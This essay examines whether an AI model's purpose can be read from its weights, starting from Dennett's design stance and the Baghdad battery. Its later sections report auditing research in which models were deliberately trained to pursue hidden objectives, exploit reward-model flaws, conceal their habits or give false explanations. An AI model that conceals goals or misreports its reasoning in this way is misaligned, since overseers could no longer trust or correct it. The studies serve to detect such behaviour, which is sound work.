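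Studying an artifact's structure can fail to reveal a purpose that somebody improvised. Dennett mentions that an obsolete DEC-10 mainframe computer makes a fine anchor for a large boat mooring. Nobody would guess this use from the computer's circuits, since its owner may have chosen it only because it was available.

Some features of a product also have little to do with its function, Vaesen argues. In the 1920s, a device called the Tricho System removed unwanted hair with X-rays but caused skin cancer. People expect a hair remover not to cause cancer, but Vaesen would leave such expectations out of the description of its function, because the list of things it shouldn't do is endless. A guard on a razor may therefore show what its designer wanted to avoid, but little about what the razor is for.

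### Evidence from psychology

Krist Vaesen and Melissa van Amerongen argued in 2008 that people don't interpret artifacts the way Dennett proposes, and that they shouldn't. *La hermenéutica artefactual de Daniel Dennett* (León and Lawler 2019) describes the psychological experiments behind this criticism and defends Dennett against it.

In one experiment, the psychologist Deborah Kelemen showed people a picture of an object and told them a story in which its inventor built it to stretch clothes that had shrunk in the wash, then gave it to a friend who regularly used it to stretch his back. Most participants said the object was for stretching clothes.

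In other experiments, participants gave less weight to the inventor's intention. Chaigneau described someone who tried to make a mop by tying strips of nylon to a pole. Participants would not call the result a mop, because nylon doesn't soak up water. When Siegel and Callanan told stories in which many people, instead of one friend, had adopted a new use for an object, participants tended to favour that use over the original one.

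Vaesen and van Amerongen conclude that psychologists agree a designer's intentions matter to people and disagree only about how much. León and Lawler reply that Dennett picks out and recommends the part of people's practice that works well, rather than trying to describe all of it.

That reply seems fair, since a common way of judging can still be mistaken. The clothes-stretcher experiment also tests something slightly different from Dennett's method. Kelemen told participants what the inventor intended, whereas an archaeologist with an unfamiliar object has to work that out.

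### Batteries or scroll containers?

Vaesen and van Amerongen's archaeological example is a group of clay vessels, roughly 2,000 years old, often called the Babylonian or Baghdad batteries. The best known, found near Baghdad in 1936, contained a copper cylinder with an iron rod inside it, held in place by bitumen, a natural tar. Wilhelm König, who worked at the museum in Baghdad, suggested that it was a battery, since copper and iron produce a voltage when placed in a suitable liquid without touching.

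Bazes (2026), in *The Baghdad Battery*, revives this theory with a new replica. Lemon juice between the iron and the copper gave only about 0.35 volts. Bazes also filled the clay jar around the copper with lye. The tin solder on the copper then reacted with air that came through the unglazed clay, adding more than 1.1 volts. The two cells together gave over 1.4 volts, enough to etch a copper plate overnight. Bazes argues that this explains why the maker used solder and an unglazed jar, and finds it "difficult to conceive of another use" for the design.

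Archaeologists have mostly rejected the theory that the vessels were batteries. Orfila (2026), in *Could Ancient Mesopotamians Have Built a Battery?*, reports objections from one of them, William Hafford. Replicas work because their builders follow a drawing by König, who never saw the vessel intact and drew its pieces assembled as a battery. Excavators have found no wires, and the bitumen leaves nowhere to attach one to the metal core. Some of the vessels contain several metal cylinders. The vessels lay in the foundations of a building, near bowls used for incantations. Hafford thinks they were ritual jars for trapping evil spirits and the iron rods were nails.

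On another reading, the vessels held sacred scrolls. *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts* (Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues, 2010) reports Vaesen and van Amerongen's explanation that the makers used copper and iron because they believed these metals protected the scrolls against divine terror. Eggert, a researcher quoted in IFLScience's *Infamous Baghdad Battery Was Capable of Producing More Power Than We Thought*, thinks that work on the magical meaning of metals answers the battery theorists' favourite question, "What else could it have been?"

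Some of Hafford's objections are about how well the vessels would work as batteries, such as the lack of a place for a wire. Someone who applied Dennett's method to the vessels instead of to the drawing might therefore have rejected König's theory. But the method would not have led them to conclude that the vessels were for scrolls. Copper and iron don't actually protect anything from divine terror, so the choice of metals makes sense only to someone who knows what the makers believed.

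León and Lawler accept that Dennett may have to say the vessels were, in some sense, batteries, even if the people who kept scrolls in them didn't know it, and they consider this a weakness in his theory. It would be odd for an archaeologist to call the vessels batteries, though perhaps no odder than calling an old iron a bookend.

León and Lawler also mention chemical tests that found no sign of the reaction a battery would have caused. Use often leaves such traces, like scratches on a knife or soot on a lamp. A weights file has none, because answering requests doesn't change the weights.

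### Two design stances

Dennett's method belongs to what he calls the design stance, in which an observer predicts a thing's behavior by assuming that its parts have functions and perform them well. He distinguishes it from the physical stance, which relies on the thing's material and the laws of nature, and the intentional stance, which treats the thing as a rational agent with beliefs and goals.

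Vermaas and colleagues find that Dennett uses the design stance in two ways. In some passages he ignores the designer's intentions, and in others he reconstructs them. They propose to split it:

- **Teleological design stance:** The observer assigns the purpose and the functions, relying on the observer's own goals and knowledge.
- **Intentional designer stance:** The observer tries to work out the purpose and the functions that a designer assigned, given what the designer wanted and believed.

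Engineers use the word "function" both for what a part happens to do and for what its designer intended it to do. After an explosion in a gas tank, an investigator may report that a sparking switch functioned as a detonator. Nobody designed it to be one, and the report doesn't imply that anybody did. But when engineers say that a door buzzer's function is to make a sound, they normally mean that its designer chose this effect for its users.

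A design can look irrational until the observer considers the designer. A European customer may wonder why a website asks for both a country and a state, but the form makes sense if its designer had in mind a country divided into states. Similarly, an observer who relies on modern chemistry will take the Babylonian vessels for batteries, and has to consider the makers' beliefs to conclude that the vessels held scrolls.

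León and Lawler think the split is unnecessary. On their reading, Dennett never needed real designers, because someone who takes a machine apart to see how it works only has to imagine a sensible designer and ask what that person would have been trying to do. This removes the contradiction, but even an imaginary designer must have beliefs. The vessels alone don't show whether to imagine a designer who knew modern chemistry and so would be making a battery, or one who feared divine terror and so would be protecting a text.

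The distinction also applies to the part of the recruiter's network that raises the scores of applicants who row. An engineer can truthfully say that this part functions as a filter in favour of rowers, in the same sense that the switch functioned as a detonator, without implying that anyone wanted one.

### Neuroscience on a microprocessor

Researchers can examine every part of a machine and still misread what the parts do. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested standard methods of brain research on the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers already understand completely.

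Another team had dissolved the casing of several of these chips in acid, photographed the circuits under a microscope and mapped the connections between 3,510 transistors, the switches the chip computes with. Jonas and Kording used this map to simulate the chip and record what every transistor did while the chip started up the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment equivalent to damaging one brain cell at a time. The experiment forced each transistor in a simulated chip to stay on and tested whether three video games still drew their first pictures. Forcing a transistor on stopped all three games for 1,560 transistors, two games for 200, and only one game for 186. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as steps in adding numbers, that many programs need, so it would be careless to call one a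 "Donkey Kong transistor" because forcing it on stopped only that game.

The methods that relied on recording were misleading in other ways.

| What they measured | What they found | What they knew about the chip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How each transistor's switching varied with the brightness of the latest dot on the screen | A few transistors followed the brightness closely | The five they examined had no direct connection with brightness |
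| Average activity in different regions | Rhythms like those in recordings of brains | The rhythms were by-products of the computation |
| Whether activity in one region helped to predict activity in another | Several real influences between regions | The method missed an obvious influence during Pitfall |
| Six signals that summarised the activity of all the transistors | Some matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory | The matches were real, but they explained little about how the chip processes information |

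An engineering student could have explained the chip much better. None of the methods revealed that it fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out (perhaps by adding two stored numbers), and then fetches the next one.

Jonas and Kording blame the methods rather than concluding that the chip is impossible to understand. They suggest that researchers would have learned more by controlling exactly which instructions the chip was running, or by knowing to look for circuits that add. They also warn against generalising too quickly from a processor to a brain. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play the games, so Jonas and Kording recorded only the first ten seconds of each. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* takes a broader lesson from the experiment and questions whether examining a processor is the best way to find out what governs behaviour.

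The experiment examined how the chip works, not what it is for. A complete explanation of its circuits would show that it can follow instructions, but not that somebody had bought it to play Donkey Kong, since the game's instructions came from outside the chip. On the causal-role theory, a transistor that the game needs has a function in running Donkey Kong. But it would be a mistake to treat this as the transistor's general purpose, since the researchers tested the chip with only three games.

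Someone who tested the recruiter's model only on job applications could make the same mistake. A part that the rankings depend on might do something basic, such as tracking who a sentence is about, and the cookery site's translations might depend on it just as much.

### Weighing evidence with Bayes' rule

How strongly a feature supports a purpose depends on how often things with other purposes have the same feature. Bayes' rule makes this exact. If H is the hypothesis that a file is for medical use, and E is what the inspector finds in it, then

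P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / [P(E given H) × P(H) + P(E given not-H) × P(not-H)]

Here P(H) is the probability of H before the inspection, and P(E given H) is the probability of finding E if H is true.

All the numbers in the following example are invented. An inspector picks a file at random from 100,000 image classifiers, of which 1,000 are for medical use. So P(H) is 0.01. Tests show that the file accepts chest X-rays and does one thing well, which is to estimate the probability of pneumonia. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 medical classifiers do this, and that 10 of the other 99,000 do too, perhaps because students built them as programming exercises. Then

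P(H given E) = (0.1 × 0.01) / (0.1 × 0.01 + 0.0001 × 0.99) ≈ 0.91

The inspection has raised the probability from 1% to 91%, because a network that only detects pneumonia would be a strange thing to build for most other purposes.

Now suppose that the inspector picks a file from 100,000 language models, of which 1,000 are again for medical use. The file answers medical questions well, as do 950 of the medical models and 89,100 of the others. Only 950 of the 90,050 models with this skill are for medical use, so the probability that the file is for medical use rises from 1% to about 1.05%. A general-purpose model would probably have this skill whatever its developer intended, because its training text included a good deal of medicine.

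A lopsided set of skills would be better evidence. Suppose that 300 of the medical models and 297 of the others are good at medicine and poor at everything else. A model with this pattern has about an even chance of being for medical use. If the inspector doesn't find the pattern, the probability falls only from 1% to 0.7%, because many medical products in this example use a general model without changing it.

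Dennett's examples fit the same rule. The Antikythera mechanism is probably a planetarium because gears made for another purpose would be very unlikely to match the motions of the planets. Bazes in effect makes the same claim about the vessels, that hardly anything except a battery would have their design. This claim is weaker because the magical meaning of metals gives the maker of a ritual jar a reason to use copper and iron. The vessels were also unlikely to be batteries to begin with, because there is so little other evidence that anyone at the time used electricity.

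León and Lawler recall another of Dennett's Martian stories, which is closer to the case of language models. The Martians examine an electronic typewriter and find an 8088 chip, a complete computer that can do far more than a typewriter needs. They would struggle to work out what the chip is for, because they don't know that installing a mass-produced computer was cheaper than designing a chip just for typewriters. A recruitment firm may likewise find it cheaper to use a general model than to train one that can only rank applicants. As more firms do this, an inspector will learn less from the weights about what each copy is for.

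Even the pneumonia detector's structure leaves open whether its purpose is diagnosis or research, which can matter in law. A hospital might use it to diagnose patients, and a university might use the same file only to study how such networks work. If both would want the same design, P(E given H) is the same for each purpose, and an inspector who began with even odds between them would still have even odds after testing every weight. In *Brain Products*, the court faced a similar choice between research and medicine and relied on what the manufacturer intended.

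## What inspecting code and weights has revealed

When a product's structure does not reveal its purpose, an inspector has to look for other signs of it. Software often contains such signs, because programmers write notes about their intentions in the code.

### Notes in the code

Suppose the recruitment firm had written its CV ranker by hand instead of using a language model. One part of the code is named "score_applicant", and a comment above it reads "For shortlisting. Ignore hobbies." The instructions below it add up points for qualifications and experience. If someone changed the name to "sort_recipes" throughout and deleted the comment, the program would still give each CV the same score as before.

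Names and comments are people's testimony about what they meant the program to do, kept in the same file as the program. This testimony can be very useful. For example, a comment reading "returns the factorial" would show that the program with the mistyped plus sign contains a mistake. But a programmer can also forget to update a comment, copy it from another project or lie in it.

What a program computes can also be evidence of intention. If a line below the comment about hobbies adds five points whenever a CV contains the word "rowing", the inspector has good reason to disbelieve the comment, because somebody probably wrote that line on purpose. A preference for rowers in a network's weights is much weaker evidence of intention, because training can produce such a preference by accident.

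Developers also write training scripts, the programs that train a network and specify its training data and measure of success. To an intentionalist, a script is more testimony about what the developer wanted. On an etiological theory, if training counts as selection, the script is closer to a record of the facts that give the network its function. For example, if a script rewards any answer that raters like, but a comment calls this "honesty training", the network's function depends on the reward rather than the comment. Developers who publish a model's weights often withhold the script and the data.

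A system prompt can describe an AI system's purpose and also affect its behavior. If the recruiter's product contains the instruction "Score this applicant from 0 to 100", deleting it may stop the product from ranking anyone. This makes the prompt better evidence of purpose than a code comment, though an inspector who has only the weights won't see it. A prompt can still mislead about where a model came from. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave the test models in *AuditBench* a prompt that identified each one as the fictitious "PRISM-4 from Nexus Research".

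### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no general method can work out what a program does from its instructions alone. His theorem covers properties of what programs compute, meaning which output they give for each input, not the length of their code or the names in it. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether that program has it.

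The proof is easiest to follow for one property, such as doubling any number the user types. Suppose someone had an algorithm that could tell whether any given program does this.

1. Take any program M and any input x.
2. Write a new program that runs M on x, ignores the result, and then doubles the number the user typed in.
3. If M eventually stops, the new program doubles numbers. If M runs for ever, the new program never prints anything.
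4. So by checking whether the new program doubles numbers, the algorithm would reveal whether M stops on x.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program and input, whether the program stops. An algorithm for recognising doubling therefore can't exist either, and a similar argument works for the other properties.

It may still be possible to know what a particular AI model does. Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but people often prove things about individual ones. A language model is also simpler in one respect than programs in general, because it accepts only a limited amount of text at a time and performs a fixed number of operations to choose the next piece of text, then stops. An inspector could therefore, in principle, try every input.

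A language model has far too many possible inputs to test them all in practice. A model that uses 50,000 different word pieces and accepts 1,000 of them at once has 50,000<sup>1,000</sup> full-length inputs, or about 10<sup>4,699</sup>. This difficulty comes from the number of inputs, not from Rice's theorem. The theorem becomes more relevant to an AI agent that can run indefinitely and store unlimited notes.

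Rice's theorem doesn't cover purpose. The recruiter's copy and the cookery site's copy give the same outputs for the same inputs, so even a complete table of those outputs wouldn't show which copy was for ranking applicants.

For a very small network, researchers can get quite close to such a table. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) studied a network that plays the video game Breakout. OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra had written its weights directly, without training. Two language models independently translated the weights into ordinary Python code, which chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game situations the researchers tested. The Python code shows when the network moves the paddle, but not that the network was made to test whether an AI model could write weights.

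### Reading weights as text

Goworek and colleagues followed up an experiment at MIT in which Takehi and colleagues gave Astra the weights of small networks as rows of numbers and asked what the networks did. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) repeated the MIT experiment with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. As safeguards, Kundu fixed the grading rules in advance, made several attempts with most networks and included ten untrained networks. Claude recognised all ten as untrained, so weights can at least show whether training has taken place.

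Claude was less reliable about what the training was for.

| What Claude had to identify | Correct answers | Most common wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Atari game a network plays | 14 of 20 | Breakout |
| The simple control task a network performs | 13 of 40 | A standard task with the same number of inputs and outputs |
| The shape an image generator draws | 9 of 15, one of them through a lenient grading rule | Handwritten digits |
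| The language a text generator learned from | 5 of 15 | English |

The last result is worse than it looks, because Claude answered "English" all 15 times, including five attempts with a network trained on Python code and five with one trained on Japanese in Roman letters. Yet in every attempt it correctly found the part of the network that copies earlier patterns in a text. Claude could work out how that part operated but not what kind of text the network had learned from.

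The Atari networks took the console's 128 bytes of memory as input. Claude looked for bytes with unusually large weights and compared them with published lists of what each byte stores. In Breakout, for instance, byte 99 holds the ball's horizontal position. Kundu counts finding the important bytes as reading the weights, but counts naming them as recall. With Ms. Pac-Man, Claude found the important bytes but remembered no list that matched them, and it failed all five times.

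Goworek and colleagues got a similar result with three new games they designed. Astra had identified familiar games almost perfectly, but with the new ones it mostly worked out where things were on the board and missed how the game worked. Recognising a network's task seems to depend heavily on already knowing the task. Similarly, nobody could have identified the Antikythera mechanism as a planetarium without knowing something about ancient astronomy.

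A reader of weights may also guess from superficial clues. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* guards against this in a test on image classifiers. Its prompt warns that small images and ten classes don't identify a dataset, because several datasets have both. In *Weight Oracles* (2026), researchers trained a language model to calculate a tiny network's outputs from its weights, but accuracy stalled at 45% when the model had to do the calculation in one pass. It had learned a shortcut that used the network's inputs but not its weights.

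Another of Kundu's experiments bears more directly on purpose. In a game called MountainCar, a weak car has to swing back and forth to gain enough speed to reach a flag on a hill. Kundu trained a network by rewarding it for any progress to the right. The network always pushed right and never reached the flag in 1,024 attempts. Claude received the weights, the game's code and a recording of one attempt, and had to repair the network without testing the repair. All five repaired networks reached the flag in at least 99.9% of attempts.

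Claude correctly explained why the car got stuck, but never guessed the reward that had led the network to behave this way. Kundu notes that the prompt didn't contain enough information to work out the reward. On an etiological theory, pushing right was arguably the network's function, since that is what training had rewarded. Kundu had also wanted a network that failed, so that there would be something to repair in the experiment. The network was faulty only when judged by whether it reached the flag, and Claude knew about the flag from the game's code, not from the weights.

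### Auditing a model for a hidden habit

In another test, Kundu gave Claude pairs of small language models and asked which one in each pair was sycophantic, meaning it repeated whatever answer the user suggested. Claude chose correctly in all six attempts, whereas Astra had failed in all four of its attempts at a similar test. But there were only three pairs, and three correct guesses in a row would happen by luck one time in eight. Claude also knew what to look for and had another model for comparison, advantages an inspector usually lacks.

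For a blind audit in 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to seek high scores from the programs that rate models' answers, even by exploiting those programs' flaws, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams investigated the model without knowing this. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three teams found the hidden objective. Those three had the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only talk to the model.

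One of the teams' tools was a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into simpler features that people can often label with a topic. But the training data contained invented documents that described the rating programs' flaws, so a team could find the explanation by searching the data. The teams recovered a disposition, meaning a tendency to behave in a certain way, and evidence of the training that produced it. The audit shows that inspection can work under good conditions, but it doesn't show how much of the success came from the weights.

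Sheshadri and colleagues made this kind of audit repeatable by replacing human teams with an AI investigator. They trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 habits, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy. They used two ways of instilling each habit and two ways of training the model not to confess it, which made 56 models. The investigator could chat with a model and use one extra tool, but it had neither the training data nor an unaltered model for comparison. It then made ten guesses, and the researchers counted the audit as successful if any guess was right.

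The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of its audits with chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used another model to write many different fragments of text for the test model to continue, and didn't look inside the network. Tools that did look inside helped with some models. They raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned their habit from documents and had the weaker training against confession. With the stronger training, the investigator did slightly worse using these tools than with chat alone.

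Some individual cases show how a clue inside a network can help an investigator discover a model's habit. One model was sceptical of proposals to regulate AI, and the investigator found this in only one of 16 attempts by chatting alone. With a sparse autoencoder, the investigator found features connected with AI governance and criticism of government, asked about policy, and succeeded in eight of 16 attempts. Other tools had higher success rates.

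Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. None of the tools for examining a model's internals helped with this one. But when the investigator had the model write the user's side of a conversation, it repeatedly produced users who worked at Anthropic. This pattern, a trace of the model's training, led the investigator to check how the model treated people from different companies.

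Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, tested how much examining a model's internals adds to what an inspector can learn from its answers. They trained 720 models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by a hidden rule that used one to four of ten facts. Some models also learned to explain their rule truthfully, some to explain it falsely, and the rest to give no explanation. An AI investigator without access to the original model or the training data saw ten of a model's decisions and tried to predict others.

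| What the investigator had besides the ten decisions | Models that give no explanation | Models that explain truthfully | Models that explain falsely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| The best method for looking inside | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |

The best method, which estimates how strongly each fact affects the decision, was useful because it worked about equally well whether the model's explanations were true or false. Most of the other internal methods, including sparse autoencoders, added almost no information beyond the ten decisions. Zhong and colleagues found that these methods mostly detected which facts the model was reading about, rather than those its decision depended on. With rules that used four facts, every method's accuracy was close to 60%, not much better than tossing a coin.

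Like a comment in code, a model's explanation of its own decisions is helpful if true and harmful if false. In Pando, an inspector could test an explanation against the model's decisions, but a comment about what a program is for can't be tested this way.

### Comparing a model with its original

Developers often adapt an existing language model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller collection of text. An inspector who has both versions can compare them, which usually gives much clearer results than studying the fine-tuned model alone.

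Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both versions on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text. For each of the first five word pieces, they subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the result:

average difference = mean of (fine-tuned activations − original activations)

They then translated this difference into words, or added it to the fine-tuned model's activations to exaggerate the effects of fine-tuning. One of their models had acquired a preference for cats from training data containing only number sequences. When they exaggerated the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model began writing about "a cozy cat coffee".

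An AI investigator given these results identified the general aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models. Without them, the best investigator reached 39%, even after asking both versions of the model 50 questions. The method requires the original model but not the training data. It recovers a trace of training, which may be the topic of the data or, as with the cats, a disposition that the data produced.

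The traces were strong partly because the training was narrow. When Minder and colleagues mixed an equal amount of unrelated text into the training data, the investigator could no longer reliably identify more than the general topic. The broad fine-tuning that turns a text predictor into a chatbot left little or no trace. The purpose of a company's general assistant would therefore be much harder to identify than that of a model trained on 40,000 documents about cakes.

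An inspector can make a similar comparison without seeing the weights. Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, used only the probabilities that the two versions gave to each possible next word piece. In its simplest setting, their method scores a word piece by

score = (probability in the fine-tuned model)<sup>2</sup> / (probability in the original model)

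Suppose both models give "the" a probability of 0.5, while "Rodriguez" has a probability of 0.2 in the fine-tuned model and 0.01 in the original. The scores are 0.5 for "the" and 4 for "Rodriguez", so the method is eight times as likely to choose "Rodriguez", although both models give "the" a higher probability. The method also excludes words that are very unlikely under the fine-tuned model.

The researchers applied this to 20 models that others had fine-tuned on false facts about topics such as baking and drug approval. For 16 of them, the method recovered several exact details, including names and numbers. It also recovered a name the researchers had not been looking for, Dr. Elena Rodriguez, a fictional expert who appeared as a cake researcher, the chair of a drug committee and an expert on Roman concrete. The language model that wrote the training documents had kept reusing her, and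 the fine-tuned models had learned her name along with the false facts.

This illustrates the difference between a trace of training and somebody's intention. The people who made the models meant to plant the false facts and didn't mean to plant Dr. Rodriguez, but both showed up in the same comparison. The researchers could tell them apart because they had a list of the intended facts. The models' makers planted those facts for research into how language models take in false information and how others might detect it, not to mislead bakers.

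Comparing weights does not help if the model has not been fine-tuned. In the three-firm example, none of the firms changed the weights, so subtracting the developer's weights from the recruiter's would give zero everywhere and show no trace of the recruiter's decision to use the model for hiring.

### Recovering the training data

A model's training data would be useful evidence of its purpose, because a model fine-tuned entirely on CVs is probably for recruitment. The simplest way to infer the training data from the weights is to train another network to do it. In 2024, *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts* did this for categories of training data, using each published model as a single training example.

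Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, tried to find text that would have had the same effect on a model as the data used to fine-tune it. They calculated how training on each of many Wikipedia passages would move the original model's weights, and chose passages whose combined effect pointed in the same direction as the actual change. Suppose fine-tuning changed the weights of a two-weight network by (3, 1). A passage that would move them by (2, 1) scores 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7, and one that would move them by (−1, 2) scores −1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = −1, so the researchers would prefer the first.

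To test this on a model that sorts news stories into four categories, Morris and colleagues trained a new model on 1,000 passages chosen this way. The new model sorted 80% of stories correctly, compared with 65% for a model trained on random passages and 88% for one trained on the real data. The chosen passages shared only slightly more vocabulary with the real data than random ones did, so the researchers had recovered a fairly good substitute for the training data rather than the data itself. They needed both versions of the original model to do this, but none of its training text.

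*WARP* (2026) estimates how much of a model's training data came from each of several subject areas, with an average error of 0.046 for BERT and 0.104 for GPT-2-Small, two older language models. *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026) describes a method meant to reconstruct individual training examples, but it uses the change in the weights during training, so an inspector would also need the weights from before training.

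A fine-tuned model may also be able to describe in words how fine-tuning changed its behaviour. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences* (2025) presents a small add-on that makes a model do this. The researchers trained it on many examples of altered models, each paired with a correct description of the change. An add-on trained on one kind of change was almost useless for another, which suggests that this method, too, requires knowing roughly what to expect.

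None of this would establish the purpose of a general-purpose model. Even a perfect list of its training data would include CVs, recipes and nearly everything else, and the developer may not have intended the model for any of them in particular.

### Are the test models too easy?

Most of these experiments used models that researchers had deliberately altered, because otherwise they could not know what an inspection should find. If deliberate changes leave unusually clear signs, the success rates may overstate how well inspection works on models whose behaviors arose by accident.

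Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested this by using different methods to train models to have the same habit. The three habits were treating false claims about cakes as true, favoring Italian food and bringing up submarines in military discussions. They trained 61 models using seven methods, adjusting the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. They then trained another 96 on the outputs of models that already had a habit or were instructed to act as if they did.

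One tool the researchers used was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. With it, an investigator found the right habit 41.1% of the time in models trained directly to have it, but 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it from another trained model's outputs. When the researchers instead added the habit during one of the ordinary later stages of training, which is more realistic, the rate was 10.8%. An inspector's success could therefore depend on how a model was trained, even among models that behave in much the same way.

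Mixing in unrelated text didn't always make the habit harder to detect. It had hidden most of the traces in Minder and colleagues' experiments, but it made the oracle clearly less accurate in only two of eight comparisons and more accurate in another two. The best results generally needed an unaltered model for comparison, and Szablewski and colleagues point out that many of the most advanced models have no natural counterpart to serve as one. Some planted properties may be undetectable by any feasible inspection.

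Artificial training can also make a habit harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, examined 80 of the Pando models and found that training had damaged them. The models were worse at general conversation than the original model, and another language model could easily tell their reasoning from the original's. Some could no longer explain their decisions because they had learned to produce only a single word.

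Wang and colleagues retrained these models using a gentler method that compares a better answer with a worse one. The logit lens, a tool that translates activations into words, tended to improve most at revealing the hidden rule in the models whose general abilities recovered most. Among 19 models from the *Lottery* study, it also worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge. These correlations don't prove that the damage hid the habits, but they make it hard to say that altered models are simply too easy a test. Although some training leaves obvious traces, other training may spoil the signals that a tool relies on.

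The earlier studies mostly didn't check for such damage. According to Wang and colleagues, the blind audit and AuditBench reported how often a model displayed its planted habit, but not how well it kept its other abilities. The two studies' success rates are therefore good evidence about the models they tested, but weaker evidence about commercial products.

For a more realistic test, Wang and colleagues made medical models with biases that a real one might learn from its training data. One overdiagnosed rheumatoid arthritis in women, another recommended more aggressive treatment for young patients, and a third chose lower doses for Asian patients. An AI investigator again had more success with the less damaged models. Finding the same bias in a hospital's model would be a good reason to stop using the model, but it wouldn't show whether somebody had put the bias there or the model had learned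 it from old medical records.
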